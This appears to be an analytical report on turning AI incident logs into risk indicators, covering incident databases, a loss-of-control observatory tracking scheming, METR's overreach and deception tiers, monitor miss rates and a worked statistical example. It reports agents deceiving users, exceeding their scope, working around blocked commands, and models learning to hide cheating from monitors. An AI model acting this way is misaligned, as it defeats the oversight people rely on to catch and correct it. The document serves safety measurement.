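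The flat count is also doubtful. In a second model in the same study, fitted to the same monthly counts, incidents rose by 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007). Changing the units of time can't change a p-value, although Abraham and colleagues say the two results aren't directly comparable because the models use different time units. The monthly counts varied by about 0.87 around their average, so a trend of 0.006 per month over 128 months has a standard error of about 0.002. Chance would produce such a trend less than 1% of the time. The published p-value of 0.775 would fit a much noisier series, perhaps the monthly number of news reports about the incidents.

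If the count really rose by 0.006 a month, it rose by about 1% of its average, while the score rose by about 0.8% of its own average. Incidents would then have become more frequent but not more severe. This evidence makes it hard to prefer either series. Better severity grades alone might not help much, because a few severe incidents would still dominate the score.

### Grading harm from news reports

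MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades harm in more detail. It uses a language model to grade each entry in the AI Incident Database from 1 (negligible harm) to 5, separately for each of 13 types of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the scale is based on a classification of AI harm from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Grading each type of harm separately means nobody has to decide at the outset how much fraud equals one injury. But the grades are ordinal, so their sum would mean little. The grades for some types also barely vary. Only one incident in the database has a grade above 1 for direct environmental damage.

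MIT reports that toxic and malicious content has become more harmful over the past seven years, with fewer incidents graded negligible each year. The incidents may be getting worse, or news coverage may have changed. A chatbot insulting someone was once a novelty, but editors may now want a more serious story. If so, mild cases would stop entering the database, and the average severity grade would rise even if the incidents themselves had not changed.

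The database is also small compared with the number of incidents people report elsewhere. It added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). A project that looks for one kind of AI misbehaviour on one social network found more than 300 cases in July alone.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

That project is the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It looks for *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its users or developers don't want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions.

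Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI, contained certain keywords and included a picture or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored these from 0 to 9, and the 895 posts that scored at least 5 counted as incidents. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

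| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

These scores mostly measure how convincing the evidence of scheming is, rather than how severe the incident was. The only 8 went to an AI agent that published a blog post shaming a software maintainer who had rejected its code. A coding tool that caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business must therefore have scored 7 or less, perhaps because incompetence could explain the outage as well as scheming. The stronger model also gave each post a separate score for harm, which would be a better basis for severity weights.

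Weighting incidents by their published scores would achieve little. Nearly all incidents score 5 or 6, so the total would rise and fall almost exactly with the count. The scores add up to 3,703 points, or 5.3 per incident.

Rating errors also affect the count here, because a post counts as an incident only if it scores at least 5. About 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, so if the model had scored every post one point lower, the count would have dropped from 698 to about 182. A plain count is free of rating error only if someone can decide what belongs in the log without grading it.

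The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last. To check whether people were simply posting more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked at posts that passed the first screening, which rose 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI, which rose 1.3-fold. A general rise in complaints about AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but people may also have become better at recognising scheming and posting good evidence of it.

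More recent figures come from news reports. The observatory recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). If incidents were independent, chance would typically make two such months differ by only about 20, so something must have changed. July may have been a record for a calendar month, but "over 300" is not clearly more than the 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March.

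Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents for 2026, most of them posted by software developers. The observatory believes it misses many incidents. An incident is logged only if somebody notices the behaviour, realises that it matters and is free to post about it, and developers often can't share their employer's work.

### What the missing exposure figure rules out

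None of these reports gives the number of sessions in which AI agents could have misbehaved. The increase of 4.9 times therefore combines three unknowns:

4.9 = growth in use × growth in incidents per session × growth in reporting

If reporting grew by a factor of 1.7, as the number of posts that passed the first screening did, incidents per session must have changed as the table shows.

| Growth in use of AI agents | Change in incidents per session |
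|---|---|
| None | 2.9 times as many |
| 2 times | 1.4 times as many |
| 3 times | 4% fewer |
| 5 times | 42% fewer |

The figure of 1.7 is a guess, because more use also leads to more posts. But the table shows that the same data could mean agents became much more or much less likely to misbehave. Companies released several new agents during the study, so it is plausible that use grew a lot.

For the same reason, nobody can use the observatory's totals to rank AI products by safety. An equally safe product with ten times as many users would get about ten times as many posts. Weighting the incidents by severity doesn't solve this, because the amount of use behind them is still unknown.

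Severity grades do help distinguish growth in use from other changes. Growth in use alone raises minor and serious incidents in the same proportion, so the share that are serious stays the same. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September, states that this share rose along with the total. If so, something other than growth in use must have changed. Agents may have become more dangerous, people may have given them riskier jobs, or users may have stopped posting about minor cases.

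Analysts can sometimes find a rough substitute for exposure. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that eight deepfake tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. They also adjusted for searches for the word "deepfake". Recorded incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022. That jump could be a useful early sign, but stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, not how many deepfakes people made with it. Abraham and colleagues therefore describe the result as a pattern in reporting relative to the availability of tools, not as a measure of risk.

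AI developers shouldn't need such substitutes, because they can count sessions in their own logs. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents. Disclosure would reduce reliance on posts from X, but outsiders could calculate a rate only if companies also published the number of sessions.

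## How AI developers can turn incident logs into risk indicators

AI developers, unlike outsiders, can count every session in which their systems could have misbehaved. They still have to decide how to grade incidents, what to treat as a single incident and which changes should make them act. Published tallies, laws and warning scales handle these choices very differently.

### Tallies published so far

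Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports figures that OpenAI released in March 2026 on the AI agents that write code inside the company. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming, and about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts.

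These figures are hard to turn into a rate. If "tens of millions" means somewhere between 20 and 90 million, there were between 11 and 50 moderate alerts per million runs. Many alerts came from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work was lower, but the figures don't show by how much. Somebody also has to review an alert before it counts as a confirmed incident.

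Developers can also grade each incident on more than one scale. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for *overreach*, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for *deception*, meaning what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers run from agents that stayed within the bounds of the task to agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A language model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

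Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs.

METR rates deception and overreach on separate scales, so it doesn't have to decide how much of one is as bad as a given amount of the other. If one incident is worse than another on both scales, it is worse whatever the weights. The tiers also measure something close to potential severity, because they depend on which safeguards the agent could have got past rather than on the damage it did. But people are less likely to notice more deceptive incidents, so a log with few highly deceptive incidents is only weak evidence that they are rare.

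METR's list can't provide a rate either. It took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Of these, 13 involved Claude Mythos Preview and only one involved Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic may simply have described more incidents for one model than for the other. (For the same reason, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, warn against reading the share of harmful cases in their public collection as a measure of risk.)

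No published study seems to have tested whether tallies like these predict later incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and lists forecasting among its unsolved problems. Developers who treat a rising tally as a warning are therefore relying on evidence from other fields.

### What the law counts as serious

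Reporting laws use a single threshold. The table follows Sidhu and colleagues, except for the second row, which follows act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Who has to report | What they have to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU: providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
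| EU: providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible measures to correct them | Without undue delay |
| California: developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after loss of control of a model; theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to harm such as injury; deception that gets round the developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |

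New York has adopted California's definition. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance covers only high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models have a separate reporting template, which the Commission published in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

Most of these categories require harm to have already happened. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of the reporting duty for high-risk systems, but the duty doesn't cover near misses. California's deception clause is the main exception, since it requires developers to report deceptive behaviour even if it hurts nobody, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

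A developer could log thousands of moderate incidents without any reaching the legal threshold for reporting. A severity scale that started at that threshold would leave out nearly all the warnings, so the log should have a separate yes-or-no entry for whether an incident is reportable.

### When to escalate

Some published scales define when a pattern of incidents should cause alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. The world is at level 2 when there are isolated incidents in real use, level 3 when multiple incidents show a consistent pattern across different deployments, and level 4 when incidents are widespread. Level 4 also includes evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm.

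The main weakness of these levels is that they don't adjust for exposure. An agent with one incident per million sessions will have about one incident after a million sessions, which looks isolated, and about 100 after 100 million, which looks widespread. That may be acceptable for a government that wants to know how many incidents to expect in total, but a developer can't use the levels to tell whether its agents are getting worse.

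*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of escalation rules on ten incidents, some real and some only alleged. The rules worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that builds up from many small events. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image, judged separately, might have had a severity of 2 or 3 out of 5, so rules that consider one incident at a time, including California's, would miss the pattern.

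Gomez and colleagues grouped incidents that share a root cause and graded each group as a whole. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to do the same with computer failures. But even as a whole, the Grok episode reached only level 3 on a severity scale with numerical definitions, though it did so in several categories of harm, and the rules required level 4 for escalation. The decision to escalate it therefore seems to have depended on judgement rather than the written scale. Using only the highest grade in any one category ignores how many categories an incident affects, while adding the grades together would require a weight for each category.

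AI developers can monitor harm that never stops the way banks monitor fraud, by setting a normal level of losses and acting when losses exceed it. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. Any fixed limit on the number of such cases would be exceeded either every week or never, but a sudden rise in the percentage would be a useful warning. However, a developer with a bad record could treat that record as normal, so somebody also has to judge whether the normal level is acceptable.

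### Deciding what counts as one incident

A developer's first step is to write down which events belong in the log. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The answer depends on what the developer wants to know, so it is best to store enough information to count both ways.

If an agent tries twelve times in one session to get around a blocked command, the attempts should count as one incident, for the same reason that the US truck regulator merged duplicate violations within an inspection. A software bug that causes the same failure in 300 sessions is harder to count. Each session was a separate chance of harm, so all 300 belong in a forecast of how much harm to expect. But all 300 failures come from one weakness, and fixing it would prevent them all. Each incident should therefore have its own ID and a second ID for its root cause.

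Ignoring shared causes also makes a count look more precise than it is. If 100 incidents come from 100 unrelated causes, the count typically varies by about 10. If they come from 10 causes that each produce 10 incidents, the number of causes varies by about 3, and the count varies by about 32. A manager who assumed the incidents were independent would then mistake random variation for a real change.

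Incidents from deliberate tests need a separate log because their number depends on how hard the testers try. Mixing them with incidents from ordinary use would make a developer look worse for testing more. METR leaves out tests designed to make a model misbehave, and OpenAI's moderate alerts would be more useful if they excluded such tests too.

### Recording exposure

A developer should record the total number of sessions alongside the incidents, including sessions without incidents. The session count alone may not be enough, because an agent that works for ten hours has more opportunities to cause trouble than one that answers a question. The number of actions, such as commands run or web pages opened, is a useful second measure. If the risk per action stays constant but the average session contains twice as many actions, incidents per session will double.

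The log should also divide sessions by what the agent could do. An agent that can only read files can't delete a database. If developers count read-only sessions together with those in which the agent could make changes, a surge in read-only use will lower the overall incident rate and hide a problem in the riskier sessions.

### Grading actual and potential severity

Each incident needs separate grades for actual and potential severity, because the two can differ widely. Gomez and colleagues describe a case in which security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million of the tokens that programs use to log in. The actual severity was 2 or 3 out of 5, because researchers found the hole. If criminals had found it, the severity could have been 4 or 5.

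Actual severity helps determine whether the developer must report the incident and what it owes the people affected. Potential severity is more useful as a warning, but grading it requires a rule, because an imaginative reviewer can picture almost any mistake leading to a catastrophe. METR's tiers suggest a rule in which reviewers ask which safeguards the agent got past and which remained, and give the highest grade only if little or nothing was left to stop it.

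### Keeping a rate for each level and cause

Incidents with different causes can lead to different accidents, so a developer should count them separately. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three types of cause. *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects it to tools. *Contextual factors* come from the particular job, such as a vague request or a tool with more access than the job needs. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's own mistakes, such as misreading information or choosing a bad plan.

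Many incidents have more than one type of cause. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions that trick an agent into sending private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to filter such text is a system factor. The developer can record both, then pick one main cause for the totals to avoid counting the incident twice. The cause the developer can most easily remove is a sensible choice.

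To identify the cause of an incident, investigators need the user's instructions, the agent's actions, its written reasoning if it has any, and details of the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases usually lack such information, which can be sensitive. Before an incident happens, developers should decide how long to keep this information and how to protect users' privacy while they hold it.

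Three severity levels and three types of cause give nine rates. The rates for the most severe level will often be based on zero or one incident, so shrinking them towards the average is useful if a developer wants to rank products or causes.

### Two quarters of a log

The following invented log covers a developer's 2 million sessions in the first quarter and 5 million in the second. The developer grades incidents from level 1 (mildest) to level 3 (most severe). Rates are per million sessions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

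| Level | Incidents, Q1 | Incidents, Q2 | Rate, Q1 | Rate, Q2 | Q2 rate divided by Q1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 700 | 200 (181–221) | 140 (130–151) | 0.70 (0.62–0.79) |
| 2 | 40 | 90 | 20 (14–27) | 18 (14–22) | 0.90 (0.62–1.31) |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 1.0 (0.1–3.6) | 1.6 (0.7–3.2) | 1.6 (0.3–15) |
| All | 442 | 798 | 221 (201–243) | 160 (149–171) | 0.72 (0.64–0.81) |

The incident rate fell by 28%, and chance is very unlikely to explain such a large fall. The rate of level 3 incidents rose by 60%, but this is based on only ten incidents. The second quarter had five of the seven million sessions, so if the true rate stayed the same, each level 3 incident had a 5/7 chance of happening then. The probability that at least eight of the ten did is

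Σ C(10, k) (5/7)^k (2/7)^(10−k), for k = 8, 9 and 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k incidents from ten. This comes to about 0.42, so a rise at least this large would happen by luck in two cases out of five.

Severity weights change the answer.

| Weights for levels 1, 2 and 3 | Score per million, Q1 | Score per million, Q2 | Change | Change as a multiple of its typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
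| 1, 1, 1 | 221 | 160 | −28% | 5.1 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 500 | 480 | −4% | 0.2 |
| 1, 10, 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,920 | +37% | 0.6 |

The last column uses the noise formula for weighted sums. A developer who chose weights of 1, 10 and 100 would report a slight improvement, and one who chose 1,000 instead of 100 for level 3 would report a serious decline. Both changes are small compared with the noise, so neither report would be justified.

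If level 2 has a weight of 10, the break-even weight for level 3 is about 133. It would be 200 if the second quarter had seven level 3 incidents instead of eight, and 100 if it had nine. Because a single incident changes the break-even weight this much, reading the ten reports is more useful here than arguing about the weights.

Even the clear fall in level 1 incidents may not mean that the agent improved. Suppose all the sessions in the first quarter were coding tasks, with 200 level 1 incidents per million. In the second quarter, the developer had 3 million coding sessions at the same rate, plus 2 million simpler sessions at 50 per million. That makes 600 + 100 = 700 incidents, as in the log. The overall rate fell by 30% although neither kind of task became safer.

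Longer sessions could have the opposite effect. If the average session had 20 actions in the first quarter and 30 in the second, the rate of level 3 incidents per action rose by 7%, not 60%. The developer can check both explanations by recording the type and length of each session.

The rates alone also don't show how many incidents to prepare for. The number of level 3 incidents rose from two to eight, mostly because people used the agent more. If the developer expects 10 million sessions next quarter and uses the combined rate of ten incidents in 7 million sessions, it should plan for about 14 level 3 incidents.

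### Why averages can't replace reading the worst cases

Suppose the true rate of level 3 incidents had risen from 1.0 to 1.6 per million sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the developer would need about 45 million sessions in each quarter. It would log around 118 level 3 incidents before it could be reasonably confident that they had become more common.

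Individual reports can reveal a problem long before the incident rate becomes statistically clear. If six of the eight incidents in the second quarter involved the same tool, the developer can fix or remove that tool immediately. Reviewers should read every level 3 report, find out which safeguards failed and check whether milder incidents have the same cause, which takes little time with eight reports a quarter.

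For levels 1 and 2, statistics are more useful because nobody can read hundreds of reports carefully. A *control chart* plots each period's rate against limits that show its normal variation, and staff look for an explanation only when a point falls outside those limits. *Nationwide Indicators of Surface Safety at Towered Airports* (Press, 2007) recommended such charts to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which tended to compare one month's or year's count with another's.

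Wider limits cause fewer false alarms but miss smaller changes. If a developer tracks nine rates and sets each limit at twice the typical error, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given quarter is about 34%. Limits at three times the typical error reduce this to about 2%, but they would be far too lax at level 3. With an average of 5 incidents a quarter, the upper limit would be 5 + 3√5, or about 11.7, so the chart would raise no alarm until the twelfth incident that quarter.

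### Testing the measures on the developer's own log

A large developer can use its own log to test which measure predicts best, without waiting for outside research. It can divide the log by customer, product or type of task, calculate a count and several severity-weighted scores for each group in one quarter, and see which measure best identifies the groups with the highest rates of severe incidents in the next quarter.

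Eight level 3 incidents are too few for this test, but levels 2 and 3 together had 98 incidents in the second quarter. Combining them assumes that level 2 incidents are a good substitute for worse ones, which the developer should check as more data arrive. The test can also make every measure look more predictive than it is. If some customers are monitored more strictly than others, the same customers will have high rates in both quarters, even if their agents behave no worse. It would be fairer to predict the incidents found in a random sample of sessions that reviewers examine equally closely for every customer.

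### When to restart the baseline

A *baseline* is the past rate that a developer compares new figures with. It stops being valid when a new model replaces the old one, because the new model may fail in different ways. The developer should therefore keep a separate rate for each version, not just each quarter. Changes to an agent's tools or permissions can matter as much as a new model.

The developer also needs a new baseline when detection changes. If a better monitor finds incidents that the old one missed, the rate will rise even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The developer can measure the difference by running both monitors on the same sessions for a few weeks. If the old one finds 200 level 1 incidents per million sessions and the new one finds 260, dividing later level 1 rates by 1.3 makes them roughly comparable with earlier ones. Those weeks might include only one or two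 level 3 incidents, too few to calculate a correction for that level.

In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. If the log records how each incident was found, the developer can tell whether a rise in logged incidents comes from a new monitor, from customers who have just learned how to report problems, or both.

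Frequent releases leave developers little time to collect baseline data. If an agent runs a million sessions a month, has one level 3 incident per million sessions, and is replaced by a new model after two months, it will have only about two such incidents. The developer may never have enough level 3 incidents to compare two models. It can compare them on milder incidents and on identical tests before release, but it then has to assume that these results predict the worst behaviour well.

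### What zero incidents show

A log with no top-level incidents doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Suppose each of N sessions independently has a probability p of a top-level incident. The probability of seeing none is

(1 − p)^N

The upper 95% bound is the largest p that gives at least a 5% chance of seeing no incidents. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/N, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 2 million sessions without a top-level incident, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 per million. At that rate, the developer would expect 7.5 top-level incidents if it has 5 million sessions in the next quarter.

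OpenAI's figures show how reassuring the rule can look. If "tens of millions" meant 20 million runs, the upper bound would be 0.15 top-level incidents per million, or about one in 7 million runs. But this assumes that the monitor would have caught every one. If it catches only a share d of them, the bound becomes

3 / (d × N)

If d is 10%, the bound rises to 1.5 per million. Tarre reports that OpenAI acknowledged it can't yet confidently measure how many incidents its monitor misses in real use. Without a value for d, a developer can bound only the rate of incidents that the monitor would detect, not the true rate.

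Developers can estimate d by planting known examples. If the monitor catches all of 30 planted incidents, its miss rate is at most about 10% by the rule of three. But this bound applies only to incidents like the planted ones. The top level is meant for agents that seriously try to hide their behaviour, and those would probably be harder to catch.

The rule also fails if the model changes. Suppose 18 million of the 20 million runs used an older model. The bound for the new model then rests on only 2 million runs, so it is 1.5 per million, ten times as high. Similarly, if only 10,000 of the runs gave the agent enough access to cause a top-level incident, the bound for those runs is 3 in 10,000. A developer that widened access to all its agents could then see top-level incidents far more often than the bound for all 20 million runs suggests.

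After one top-level incident, the upper bound on the rate rises only from 3/N to about 4.7/N, but the developer has learned that such an incident can happen and how. This is another reason to investigate it individually instead of just updating the chart.

### The case for a single headline number

A headline number helps senior managers and regulators, who can't follow nine rates for every product and sometimes have to make a single decision, such as whether to delay a release. It also makes selective reporting harder. A developer with nine rates can nearly always find one that improved, but if it commits to a formula in advance, it has to publish the result even when it is bad.

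A severity-weighted score also has some support in law. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the AI Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A plain incident rate covers at most the probability. But the definition doesn't specify how to combine the two, which is difficult to do.

The strongest objection to severity-weighted scores is that the result depends on the weights. The same incidents in the invented log can correctly be scored as a fall of 28%, a fall of 4% or a rise of 37%. Gomez and colleagues add that putting deaths, psychological distress and damage to democracy on one scale involves value judgements and tends to favour harms that are easy to measure. A company's safety team has no special authority to decide how many privacy breaches are as bad as an injury.

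Press preferred three numbers to one: the number of incidents at each airport, the median number of days between them and the percentage that were serious. The percentage can be misleading, because a developer that eliminated minor mistakes and changed nothing else would see it rise. In the invented log, the share of incidents at level 3 more than doubled, from 0.45% to 1.0%, although the rate of level 3 incidents per session rose by only 60%. The rest of the increase came from the fall in milder incidents.

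### How people and models can game the number

Staff can improve a headline number without preventing anything. With a weight of 1,000 for level 3, regrading one of the eight incidents in the second quarter as level 2 would cut the rise in the score from 37% to 23%. Adding sessions can have a larger effect. If the developer also counted 2 million sessions in which nothing could go wrong, the second-quarter score would drop from 1,920 to 1,371 per million without any regrading, and the 37% rise would become a 2% fall.

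A plain count is also easy to manipulate, since staff can log several incidents as one or raise the threshold for logging them. Publishing the number of incidents at each severity level, the number of sessions by type and the rules for merging incidents would make these tricks easier to spot. Somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the score should also regrade a random sample of events, including some that staff decided not to log.

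When a developer trains a model to produce fewer logged incidents, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better, a problem truck companies don't have. According to Ezell and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising models for writing about cheating in their reasoning can lead them to hide undesirable behaviour. The incident rate would then fall while the danger stayed the same or grew. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one detection method out of training. If the other methods stop finding incidents but that one finds as many as before, the model has probably learned to hide them.
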